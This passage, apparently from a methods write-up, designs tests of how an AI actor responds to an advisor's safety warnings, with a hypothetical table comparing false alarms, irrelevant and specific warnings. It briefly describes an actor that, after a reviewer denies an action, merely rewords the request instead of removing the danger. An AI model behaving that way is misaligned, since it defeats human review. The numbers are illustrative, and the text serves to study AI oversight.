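The false alarms must be as plausible as the correct warnings. A tester could have one model write both kinds by instructing it either to help or to mislead, as Robinson and colleagues did with their advisor. The irrelevant warnings resemble the altered forecasts that Zhao and colleagues used, but without a gate.

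The following results are hypothetical.

| Share of drafts on which the actor stops | No warning | Irrelevant warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful drafts | 20% | 45% | 75% |
| Safe drafts | 2% | 27% | 32% |

A correct warning makes this actor stop 55 percentage points more often (75 − 20), and a false alarm makes it stop 30 points more often (32 − 2). Even an irrelevant warning adds 25 points, so that much of each effect comes from receiving any warning. The warning's specific content adds another 30 points on harmful drafts but only 5 on safe ones, so the actor does use the advice and can often tell when it is wrong. Without testing an irrelevant warning, the developer might conclude that false alarms easily fool the actor, when 25 of those 30 points come from receiving any warning.

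The test needs a fairly large sample. With 100 separate drafts in each condition and stopping rates near 50%, a difference between two conditions has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With 400 drafts in each, the margin is about 7 points. Running the same drafts in every condition, as this test does, should narrow it further.

Two additions would cover the other ways an actor can misuse an advisor. In the first, the actor decides whether to consult the advisor, and the tester records how often it does so before harmful actions. In the second, a reviewer denies an action and the actor may revise it. Experts who don't know whether the reviewer approved the first revision then judge whether the actor removed the danger or only changed the request.
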